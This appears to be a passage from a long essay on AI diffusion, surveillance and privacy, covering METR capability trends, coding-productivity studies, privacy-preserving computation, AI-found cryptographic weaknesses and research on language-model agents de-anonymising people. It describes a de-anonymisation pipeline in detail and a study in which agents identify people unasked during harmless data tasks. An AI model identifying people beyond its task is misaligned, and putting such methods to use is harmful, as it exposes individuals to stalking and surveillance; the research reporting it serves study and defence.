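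Resilience is a good policy for harms that society can survive and learn from. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that pause trading. A germ that killed billions would leave much less chance to learn. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their measures, such as encouraging openly available models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would adopt these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

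### If AI speeds up its own development

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said their argument would hold even if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one, because most limits on its power lie outside the software. Drug trials and votes in parliament, for example, would still take time. In a footnote, however, they admitted that they were more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement occurred.

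By July 2026, the main statement of the view included that exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The exception matters because AI is improving very quickly. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold each year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart for METR with much longer tasks and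 found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under different assumptions. The horizons themselves were much less certain, as one plausible kind of error could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

Long tasks in METR's tests differ from long tasks in an office. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the test tasks are self-contained, so models should be compared with a new recruit or a freelancer rather than somebody who knows the project well. Models also do worse when success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the results useful. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this did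 not surprise him.

In November METR estimated that AI might be roughly doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) thinks a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power will hold back AI research, though such a shortage could still do so later.

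All this makes it harder to defend Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. It does much less to weaken their prediction that AI would spread slowly even if inventions came quickly. They think AI usually has to learn from real use before it can take on harder work, so each advance must wait for the last one to spread. *Lab vs. Life* sets out a possible weakness in this argument, which is that an AI that became extremely good at programming might pick up general skills, such as planning, that let it advance in other fields with little feedback.

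### What happened when programmers adopted AI

Software is a good place to look for fast diffusion, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code* describes a study in which the share of new American code written with AI's help rose from 5 per cent in 2022 to 29 per cent in early 2025. In China it reached only 12 per cent. By 2026 more than 70 per cent of developers in one survey said they used AI every day.

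That is much faster than electricity spread through factories. The effect on output was far smaller. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that, in the same study, AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. Only experienced programmers gained, although beginners used AI more.

Coding tools have improved much since then. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, within a year. The company paid for as much AI as anyone wanted, so its results are closer to a best case than an average one.

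Ten months later, the average active developer was producing 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared developers with co-workers whose use of AI had not changed in the same months. This gave a more cautious estimate of 46 per cent for AI's own effect. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though productive people may use AI more. Older codebases seemed to benefit less from AI, as old factories did from electric motors. Adopting AI went with 44 per cent more pull requests in codebases begun since 2022, but only 12 per cent more in older ones, a rise too small to distinguish from chance.

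Ten months is much shorter than 40 years, which favours people who expect fast change. The company also adapted largely by letting AI check work that AI had written. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, so quality may not have suffered. But if courts and ministries adapt in the same way, they could keep up with AI and still lose much of their control over it.

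More code does not necessarily mean more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers through three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete raised coding activity by 40 per cent, interactive agents brought the total increase to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent. But according to MIT Sloan, developers with these tools started only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases. Quartz (2026) reports a wider gap for the latest tools, with 741 per cent more lines of code and 20 per cent more releases. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not rise.

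Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the parts of the job that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start with equal weight in the standard economic formula, doubling the AI's contribution raises output by 21 per cent, and making it unlimited raises output by only 26 per cent.

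This is the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it shows human bottlenecks slowing a field that has few legal barriers and enthusiastic users. But the ceiling of 26 per cent holds only while people still have to do part of the work, and the company that He and colleagues studied had already automated much of its reviewing. Even one of the sharper critiques, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Its author thinks the more important question is whether AI will eventually change what it means to be human.

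### Whether slow diffusion protects against surveillance

Economic change depends on thousands of firms, so slow adopters hold back the average, but AI surveillance can reach everyone as soon as one organisation with enough data adopts it. In an invented example, each of 1,000 hospitals has a 10 per cent chance of adopting an AI system in a given year. After a year about 100 will have it, and perhaps one patient in ten will encounter it. Now suppose that 20 government agencies each hold records on the whole population and have the same 10 per cent chance of adopting AI. If they decide independently, there is an 88 per cent chance that at least one will be using AI to read everyone's records within a year.

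Much of the adaptation that AI surveillance needs has also already happened. Over two decades, people moved their conversations and payments onto phones, which also record their journeys, and the people being watched don't have to learn a new skill. An agency that buys software to read these records relies on changes others have already made, like a factory owner who installs motors after someone else has rebuilt the factory.

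Mistakes also do less to slow the adoption of secret surveillance. Hospitals and airlines are cautious partly because people can see who was hurt and sue. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media, where it is hard to prove that a product caused a particular harm and regulators have been slow to act. Secret surveillance is closer to social media. Someone who fails a background check because software misread a message may never find out why.

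A defender of the slow view can reply that agencies face obstacles too. Their databases contain errors and are often incompatible, and a tool that works on one set of records may fail on another, as Epic's did. Buying anything can take years. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the law professor Nicholas Bagley, who complains of a "procedure fetish" in American government. False alarms cost money because officers have to follow them up, and an agency whose staff have too many bad leads to check may miss real criminals.

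These obstacles should delay surveillance that can reliably interpret data about everyone, but they offer less protection against crude surveillance. Most of the 50 prediction tools that Narayanan and Kapoor listed used old statistical methods, and officials still used such tools to make serious decisions about people. Agencies can also be hasty, as New York City was when it launched a chatbot that told businesses to break the law. When vendors or donors give police their equipment, slow purchasing procedures may not delay its use. A government willing to arrest innocent people has even less reason to wait for accurate tools.

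Private snooping requires very little adoption of AI. A stalker can subscribe to a chatbot without going through an organisation's purchasing process, and the harmless ways most subscribers use it do not protect the victim. If a service has 200 million users and only 1 per cent try its most capable model, that is still 2 million people.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that slow diffusion will solve these problems. They list mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule among the risks that become more important if AI is a normal technology, since these come from people using it for their own ends. They leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is classified, and secrecy also makes the spread of surveillance hard to track. They acknowledge that regulation is often slow. Slow diffusion protects people only if society responds faster than AI spreads, and courts and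 legislatures take time to adapt, as hospitals do.

### Data that would settle the argument

User counts are a poor measure of AI's spread because they include people who try a chatbot once a month. For the economy, the most useful figures would be the share of working hours in which people use AI, the share of AI decisions that nobody reviews, and the time between a model's release and its routine use in hospitals, courts and banks. If that time shrank to a year or two and unreviewed decisions became common, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong that AI will spread slowly in high-stakes uses. They would be right about bottlenecks if coding activity kept climbing while software releases and total software use barely grew.

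Surveillance needs different measurements, because even when few agencies have adopted AI, one of them can be using it to read everything. Researchers would have to know what share of the population's records software analyses, how often officials act on what it flags, and how many of the people affected were flagged by mistake. They would also need to know when each system began to work and when a court, legislature or newspaper first examined it. Society is adapting in time if outside scrutiny usually comes first, but if agencies routinely run these systems for years before anyone else knows, slow adoption in the rest of the economy offers little reassurance.

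## The case that privacy has grown before and can be protected

Ben Garfinkel, who has worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued in a 2020 talk, "The Case for Privacy Optimism", that technology has given people much more social privacy and much less institutional privacy over the past two centuries. He thought that most people have probably gained on balance, whereas most people who fear for privacy assume that there used to be more of it. He also thought AI might one day help people regain some privacy from institutions.

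### Life before separate bedrooms

Before industrialisation, a whole family commonly slept in one room, and in some places neighbours could walk in whenever they liked. Most people travelled on foot and seldom went far, so nearly everyone they knew also knew each other. Few could read, so a girl with a question about her body had to ask somebody, and that person might tell others. Gossip could be dangerous, because people who lived close to subsistence depended on their neighbours in a bad year and might not survive if the village shunned them.

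As economies grew, people could afford houses with more rooms. They could also afford envelopes, which Americans did not routinely use until the second half of the nineteenth century. Bicycles, trains and cars let people visit a club, a support group or a lover out of their family's sight. The internet let religious people explore their doubts without alerting their congregation, and e-readers let commuters read *Fifty Shades of Grey* without showing anyone the cover.

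Institutions learned far more about people over the same period. A king of France in 1400 would have struggled even to count his subjects, because he had few literate officials and messages travelled no faster than a horse. A modern government or large company can store and search detailed records on millions of people.

### Would anyone trade back?

Garfinkel weighs the gain against the loss by imagining a trade. Someone who went back to pre-industrial privacy could wipe their data from every government and company server, but their extended family would get a live video stream of their bedroom. Anyone who would refuse this trade has gained on balance, at least in their own eyes. Garfinkel also points to people's choices, since many would rather type an embarrassing question into Google than ask a friend, or buy a revealing product from Amazon than from a local shop.

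He is less sure about the past thirty years, and he makes two large exceptions. He finds it hard to call recent decades progress for the Uyghurs of Xinjiang, whom the Chinese government has tracked through cameras and phone apps and sent in large numbers to indoctrination camps. East Germans under the Stasi did not gain either. In his view, technology has increased people's overall privacy only where good government restrained the institutions that held their data.

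The everyday choices are rather weak evidence. Google is also quicker than a friend and usually more informative, and few people know what data it keeps. The imagined trade has a deeper problem because it relies on how people feel now. An institution can hold records harmlessly for decades until a new government finds a use for them. A Uyghur who considered the trade in 2005 might well have refused it too. The test measures the privacy people have enjoyed so far, but not the risk they have taken on.

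Chatbots seem to continue this pattern. Someone can ask one about a rash or a failing marriage without anyone at home finding out, though the company that runs it stores the conversation. Software that describes the world to blind people can also let them read their post without showing it to a carer. But AI also helps nosy acquaintances match a face in the street to photographs online or link a pseudonym to a name. Garfinkel tentatively expected AI to increase social privacy, mainly because earlier technology had, but acknowledged that the pattern might not continue.

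### A long record of warnings

Garfinkel showed his audience five decades of magazine covers that announced or predicted the death of privacy. Warren and Brandeis had already warned about cameras in 1890. After more than a century of such warnings, people may reasonably doubt the latest one, though some warnings fail to come true because somebody acts on them.

New York is an early example. A flour company printed Abigail Roberson's portrait on its advertisements without asking her, and in 1902 the state's highest court refused to help her. After a public outcry, the legislature banned the practice the next year. In the 1960s American officials considered a national data centre that would pool federal records, but the government dropped the idea after critical hearings in Congress. In 1974 Congress passed the Privacy Act, which limits how federal agencies share personal records. More recently,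 American airports installed scanners that showed staff something close to a naked picture of each passenger. After people complained, the authorities switched to software that shows a cartoon outline.

Other warnings came true. Strangers do photograph one another all the time, as Warren and Brandeis feared, and most people have got used to it. If a loss of privacy depends on how much people mind, some of the loss disappeared because they stopped minding. Warnings about government and company files were also largely right, as Garfinkel's own history shows. The record is evidence against the claim that privacy is about to vanish altogether, but it gives little reason to ignore a warning about a particular system. The protections also came from legislatures and agencies accountable to the public, and the first protection took thirteen years.

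Woodrow Hartzog, who now calls AI a death sentence for civic institutions, was more hopeful about privacy in an essay he wrote with Evan Selinger. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Stop Saying Privacy in Dead*, they argued against "privacy nihilism" and said that enough privacy remained to be worth defending, though they had criticised many ways in which companies and governments exploit personal data. People who believe privacy is already gone have little reason to oppose new surveillance.

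### Whether people fear the wrong thing

The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar thinks the debate concentrates too much on privacy. In *Why Fear Data*, he argues that data protection laws deal with intrusions on individuals and so miss the worst harms, which fall on society. He lists algorithmic discrimination, fake content, political polarisation and foreign meddling, and compares them to pollution. A rule that lets each person decide who may track them does little about these harms.

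Ben-Shahar also argues that privacy law fails to account for what data can do for people. His main example is car insurance. Some American insurers offer to track how customers drive, including sharp braking and phone use at the wheel, and charge careful drivers less. An app shows customers their mistakes. Ben-Shahar concludes from several studies that drivers who sign up have about 30 per cent fewer fatal accidents. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so he estimates that tracking every car would save 12,000 lives annually, and he wants to make tracking compulsory. California lets insurers track only mileage, even if the driver agrees to more.

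The estimate may be too high. One of the studies found that total fatal accidents fell by 4.61 per cent when 9 per cent of policyholders switched to tracking. Ben-Shahar credits the whole fall to those drivers, which implies a 51 per cent drop in their own fatal accidents. If anything else made the roads safer, the true figure is lower. Volunteers may also be unusually willing to change how they drive for a discount, although he replies that they are probably the safest drivers already and have the least room to improve. Even a third of his estimate would be 4,000 lives a year, which is a lot to lose for the sake of keeping braking habits private.

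His argument is weaker as a reply to people who fear tyranny, because tyranny also harms society. A government with a record of where every car in the country goes could see who had driven to a protest or to a journalist's house. But an insurer doesn't need to know where anyone went. The car could calculate a safety score and send only that number, which might save most of the lives without creating the record.

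### Lumpy information

Garfinkel would call the driving record "lumpy" information, because an institution that needs one fact usually has to take many others too. A guard who wants to know whether a backpack contains a bomb can open it and see everything inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. A phone company has to know which numbers its customers call, and can work out from the list that one of them is having an affair or getting chemotherapy. He thinks this lumpiness explains much of the decline in institutional privacy, because people want more and more services that require institutions to have such facts.

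A guard can use a bomb-sniffing dog to check a bag for explosives without learning what else is in it. Statisticians have a similar method for asking embarrassing questions. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 people whether they have taken an illegal drug, and each first tosses a coin in secret. Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth. If 400 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second toss, which leaves about 150 from the roughly 500 who told the truth, or 30 per cent. The researcher can estimate how common drug use is but cannot tell whether any particular person who said yes has taken the drug. This is a simple form of *differential privacy*, a family of methods that add randomness to protect individuals.

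AI could make information less lumpy in two ways. It can remove sensitive details before anyone looks, as the police equipment company Axon has done by blurring bystanders' faces in body-camera footage. It can also replace human readers. If software checks tax returns for fraud, no official has to read them, and none can look up an ex-wife's income out of curiosity.

The comparison with a dog suits simple software better than it suits a language model. A dog cannot tell its handler what else was in the bag, but a model that has read someone's diary to check for one thing can summarise the rest if asked. The diary also stays on the company's server, where a hacker or a new owner might read it. Garfinkel therefore puts most of his hope in the third way, in which institutions use data without ever holding it in readable form.

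### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Secure multiparty computation does this by splitting each piece of data between several computers. Suppose a health ministry wants to know how many patients at two hospitals have a rare disease. One hospital has 40 and the other has 70, and neither wants to reveal its figure. They use arithmetic modulo 1000, keeping only the last three digits of any result.

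The first hospital picks a random number, 683, and sends it to server A. It sends 357 to server B, because 683 and 357 add up to 1,040, which becomes 40 when the thousands digit is dropped. The second hospital splits 70 in the same way, sending 225 to server A and 845 to server B.

| | Server A receives | Server B receives | The two shares add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hospital | 683 | 357 | 40 |
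| Second hospital | 225 | 845 | 70 |
| Each server's total | 908 | 202 | 110 |

Each server adds the numbers it received and sends its total to the ministry, which adds 908 and 202 and keeps the last three digits to get 110. Server A learns nothing about the first hospital from its share, 683. The hospital would have no patients if the other share were 317, and one patient if that share were 318. Every figure from 0 to 999 is equally possible, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the real one.

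The method protects the inputs but not what can be inferred from the answer. If the ministry published the total, the first hospital could subtract its own 40 and find that the other had 70. With hundreds of hospitals, subtracting one's own figure would reveal little about any other hospital, and adding a little randomness to the total would protect them further.

Multiplication is harder than addition because the servers have to exchange messages to multiply two hidden numbers, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every word. In principle, computers can still carry out any calculation this way. Researchers in Estonia have used multiparty computation to find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate, without anyone combining the tax records with the education records. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum proposed that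 the police use it too. If a gang robs banks in three towns, detectives usually collect records of every phone that was near each bank. Multiparty computation would let them see only the few numbers that appear in all three sets.

Garfinkel considered the extreme case. If AI could do all of an institution's work on hidden data, the institution would not need to know anything about the people it served. He saw "no principled ceiling" on institutional privacy, but warned that these methods were far too slow for most purposes and probably wouldn't be used everywhere within a decade.

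### How practical the tools are in 2026

The methods still make AI much slower. *Federated Inference* (2026) ran small neural networks under multiparty computation on a laptop, which took roughly 50 to 200 times as long as usual, not counting the time for messages between computers. A task that normally takes a hundredth of a second would take between half a second and two seconds, which many people would accept. Large models take much longer. In 2023, a system called PUMA needed about five minutes for each token, or word fragment, from a model with 7 billion parameters.

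*Homomorphic encryption* needs only one server. The user encrypts a question, the server computes on it without decrypting it, and only the user can read the result. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, got a small language model to process 128 encrypted tokens in 366 seconds on one high-end chip. An earlier design took 1,652 seconds on the same chip, so progress is fast. But if each token of the reply took another 366 seconds, 100 tokens would take about ten hours.

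Confidential computing is much closer to everyday use. It relies on chips that keep data in a sealed area that even the company that owns the machine is not supposed to be able to read. The chip proves which software it is running, a step called attestation, so that users can check before they send anything. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tested models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters and found that hardware attestation added 0.07 to 0.13 per cent to the work. The models answered in two or three seconds, though the system's checks on those answers took much longer. Apple has run a private AI cloud broadly like this since 2024, and Google and Meta announced their own in 2025.

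To get this speed, users have to trust whoever designed the chip, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from supposedly sealed areas of such chips. Most people could still use AI far more privately than they do now, with little loss of speed, if the companies that run it chose to offer this. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider.

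### Institutions that don't want to know less

Zhou and colleagues' finding is a problem for Garfinkel's argument, because the institutions people most need protection from are the least likely to install such tools. The Stasi deliberately collected too much information. Garfinkel accepts that institutions abuse their power, and says he concentrates on necessity partly because they use it as an excuse. Once a police force can find a bank robber without collecting everyone's phone records, it has to explain why it still wants the records. That would help where journalists and judges can demand an explanation, but a dictator doesn't have to give one.

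These tools also don't restrict what an institution looks for. A handler can train a dog to find explosives or banned books. Similarly, a government could search everyone's messages for criticism of its leader, receive only the critics' names, and truthfully say it had learned nothing about anyone else. Nielsen's hope for surveillance that detects only catastrophic threats would depend on tools like these and on someone being able to stop the government from changing the search.

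The guarantee fails completely if all the servers work together. Servers A and B could recover the first hospital's 40 by adding 683 and 357. Adding operators makes this less likely, provided they are independent. If a system has five operators and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to cheat, the chance that all five are willing is 1 in 100,000. But if one government can order all five to hand over their shares, users' privacy depends on that government. A careful designer would put the servers in countries that distrust each other.

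### AI as a codebreaker

AI could also defeat these tools by breaking the mathematics they rely on. In July Anthropic announced attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and another improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone could check the HAWK attack by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, but the AES result was harder to check.

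A larger result followed on 30 November, when Anthropic published an AI-discovered algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve some lattice problems much faster than experts had thought possible. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and problems about them underlie several "post-quantum" encryption methods. Organisations have been moving to post-quantum methods because a big enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that nobody could still consider these lattice problems hard for quantum computers. He added in an update, quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the effect on real encryption might depend on whether anyone can improve one part of the algorithm.

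For now the attack is impractical. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the new standards would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, a number with over 300 digits. The attack also needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) told organisations that already use the standards to do nothing yet, because a mistake in a rushed change was more likely to expose their data.

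The most worrying announcement came on 5 December, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They did not say which cryptography was affected, but said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. Yet they brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests that they take the problem seriously. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a confusing week in which the NSA called for faster upgrades and, on the same day, joined other agencies in denying any "immediate and widespread threat".

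Cryptographers have always tested their systems by attacking them, and some welcome AI's help. Green wrote in July that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was already replacing its old encryption (quoted in Willison, 2026). Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, and also co-founded a company that sells homomorphic encryption.

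Green's optimism depends on AI not undermining all the hard problems at once. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) takes that possibility seriously for public-key encryption, which lets two strangers agree on a secret over a connection others can monitor. If it failed entirely, people could still exchange keys in person to encrypt their messages, but private browsing and messaging would become far less convenient.

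Advances in mathematics would weaken some tools for hidden computation more than others. No advance can recover 40 from the share 683 alone, although a spy who broke the encryption on the links to both servers could collect both shares. Homomorphic encryption is more exposed. Fan and colleagues use a scheme that relies on Ring-LWE, and the new lattice attack applies to some versions of that problem. Lattices without the special structure might be safer, but they are less efficient, and homomorphic encryption is already very slow.

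CIRG recommends combining encryption schemes that rest on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break them all, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a broken part quickly. Both measures protect only what people send after the upgrade. Intelligence agencies can store encrypted messages for decades and read them if they later learn to break the old encryption.

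## What AI can now learn about a person

Researchers could pick people out of supposedly anonymous records long before language models existed. Around 2000 Latanya Sweeney estimated that postcode, date of birth and sex were enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans. In 2006 AOL released millions of web searches with numbers in place of users' names, and reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia. Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb. In a 2013 study of phone records, knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95 per cent of the people.

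Most of these attacks needed tables of data and a specialist to design the method. But much of what people reveal online is in ordinary prose, such as a complaint about a commute or a joke about an employer, and the older methods could not analyse it.

### Putting names to accounts

Lermen and colleagues began with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles in their public biographies. A language model summarised what each person had posted and removed names, usernames and personal web addresses. An AI agent then read the summary and searched the web for the person it described. The agent named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times, and otherwise almost always declined to guess. Its *precision*, the share of its guesses that were right, was 90 per cent. Its *recall*, the share of findable people it identified correctly,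 was 67 per cent. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The agent did less well on the discussion site Reddit. It identified 13 of 25 academics and 9 of 36 people who had asked for career advice. Many of those 36 talked about software in general terms and never mentioned an employer.

It is hard to tell how much of this success was due to the search engine. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that works in four stages on a fixed collection of accounts. In the *extract* stage, a language model turns a person's posts into a short description of details such as their job, city and interests. The *search* stage converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar people get similar lists, and finds the closest candidates. In the *reason* stage, a model compares those candidates and chooses one or none. The *calibrate* stage scores how likely each match is to be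 right, so that an attacker can act only on the most likely ones.

The researchers gave this system 987 LinkedIn profiles and asked it to find the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. With the threshold set so that 99 per cent of its guesses were right, it found 45.1 per cent of them. A method adapted from the Netflix attack found 0.1 per cent, and the new system without its reasoning stage found 4.4 per cent. So most of the improvement came from the reasoning stage, in which a model reads the shortlist and weighs the clues.

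The system did far worse when it had less to read. Another test used only the opinions about films that 9,781 Reddit users had posted, and the system had to match each user's comments in the main film forum to their comments in smaller ones. It matched 2.8 per cent of them at 99 per cent precision. At 90 per cent precision, it matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

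Being among more accounts protects people less than one might expect. At 90 per cent precision, the system found 68 per cent of the LinkedIn users among 1,000 accounts and 55 per cent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues extended this trend and estimated that the system would find 45 per cent among a million accounts and 27 per cent among 100 million. The last estimate is little more than a guess, because 100 million is more than a thousand times the largest number of accounts they tested.

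All these tests probably make people look easier to find than they are. Someone who advertises their real name on a forum has little reason to hide their job when they post there. The film test included only people who had mentioned at least one film in both places. In a third test, the system matched people's Reddit comments from before and after a one-year gap. It found about a third of the people at 99 per cent precision, but everyone in the test had written at least 200 comments over three years or more. Two halves of one account also resemble each other more than a person's official account resembles their secret one.

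### When the person may not be there

In the LinkedIn test, every person sought had an account in the collection. A real investigator often does not know whether the person they want is in the collection. When most of the people sought are not in it, wrong names can outnumber right ones, as false alarms did in the example of software that looked for dissidents.

Suppose a system searches for 1,000 people who all have a match, and gives 550 correct names and about 61 wrong ones. Its precision is 90 per cent. Now suppose that only 100 of the 1,000 have a match, and the system makes wrong guesses at the same rate.

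| People with a match, out of 1,000 | Correct guesses | Wrong guesses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 550 | 61 | 90% |
| 100 | 55 | 61 | 47% |
| 10 | 5 or 6 | 61 | 8% |

An attacker can respond by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that, on the Reddit comments split by date, their system could still find about 9 per cent of the people who had a match, with 90 per cent of its identifications correct, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This would be alarming if it held in practice, but they had too little data to establish it. Among 10 million people, 1,000 would have a match and the system would find 90 of them. To stay 90 per cent correct, it could wrongly identify only 10 people, or about one per million. The researchers tested it on 5,000 people without a match. Even if it made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be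 several hundred per million, in which case it would produce thousands of wrong names along with the 90 right ones.

They also argue that a cautious system should not make more wrong guesses about ordinary users than about the people in their tests, because it would decline to answer more often. That is plausible, but nobody has checked it on people who were trying to hide.

### Anonymous interviews

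In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, after removing names and other obvious identifiers. The interviewees had not linked the interviews to their real names, so this is a more realistic test. Lermen and colleagues' agent proposed names for 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and the team judged nine of the names to be right.

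Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, tried to name the people behind all 1,250 interviews. They generally accepted a name only if it appeared in at least three of four separate runs, which gave them names for 43 people, or 3.4 per cent. They had no list of the correct names, so they could not rule out that some of the 43 were wrong.

Wen and Li therefore created interviews for which they knew the speakers' identities. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions about their lives and work. They collected facts from web pages that these people had linked to, and had a language model invent an interview with each person that hinted at some of these facts. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. Wen and Li then removed any remaining names and tested whether 15 combinations of AI model and settings could identify the speakers.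 The best five each identified between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of them.

The models' confidence ratings made the attack more practical. For six of the strongest combinations, 18 to 45 per cent of all suggested names were right, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of those marked as high or very high confidence. Three models that anyone can download also identified 15 to 28 per cent of the speakers with web search switched off, presumably because they had learned about these people in training. Taking down a web page would not remove what such a model has already learned.

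Almost everyone in this test had sought some publicity, including 128 journalists, 121 filmmakers and 101 founders or chief executives. Even among them, counting only confident answers, the average model identified 51 per cent of professors but 6 per cent of actors. Wen and Li suggest that a professor's employer and research topic are often enough to identify one person, whereas an actor shares each credit with the rest of the cast.

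The 3.4 per cent for real interviews is therefore probably a better guide than the 48 per cent to how many ordinary people AI can identify. But Wen and Li used a cheaper model for most of that work and discarded names that did not keep coming up, so the best current models might identify more people.

### Identification that nobody asked for

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents identify people while doing harmless work. Each agent received two tables of ten records, one with identities and one without, and only one person appeared in both. The agent had to answer a business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the anonymous record to the right person in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of data. OpenAI's o4-mini did so in 25 to 50 per cent, and GPT-5 in at most 25 per cent.

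So an office worker could learn, without trying to, who wrote an anonymous complaint. But Ko and colleagues designed every task so that the agent needed both tables, and comparing the records was a natural part of the job. Real tables have thousands of rows and may have nobody in common, so these percentages do not show how often this happens at work.

Ko and colleagues also repeated the Netflix attack, using plain-English instructions instead of the original specialist method. Given a slightly inaccurate record of two films that someone had rated, GPT-5 identified the right person out of 1,000 in 79.2 per cent of cases, compared with 56.0 per cent for the original method and 53.3 per cent for Claude 4.5. With four or more films, both models did about as well as the original method or better.

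Ko and colleagues gave an AI agent 40 old AOL search histories. It named the people behind 10 of them, and the researchers confirmed the names from public evidence. This linked searches about illness, debt or family trouble to named people. The researchers had chosen the 40 from about 1.6 million histories because the same places, jobs or unusual interests kept appearing in them, so a random sample would have yielded far fewer names. When they gave an agent 30 revealing ChatGPT conversations from their own group, it identified one person.

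Writing style can also link documents by the same author. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, had a model repeatedly choose the text in a small batch most likely to share an author with a given text, with the winners advancing to the next round. On anonymous reviews, the model found texts by the same author among tens of thousands with accuracy "well above chance". This is a concern for academics who review one another's papers anonymously, though a system choosing among that many texts can beat chance and still usually be wrong.

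### Photographs

AI can often work out where someone took a photograph, even without the location data that phones attach. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, excluding famous landmarks and anything that directly gave away the place. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which could also search the web, placed 26 per cent of them within a kilometre of the correct location and 58 per cent within 25 kilometres, at a cost of about 17 cents per photograph. Clues such as climate and vegetation usually narrowed down the region, while small local details helped most in finding the exact spot.

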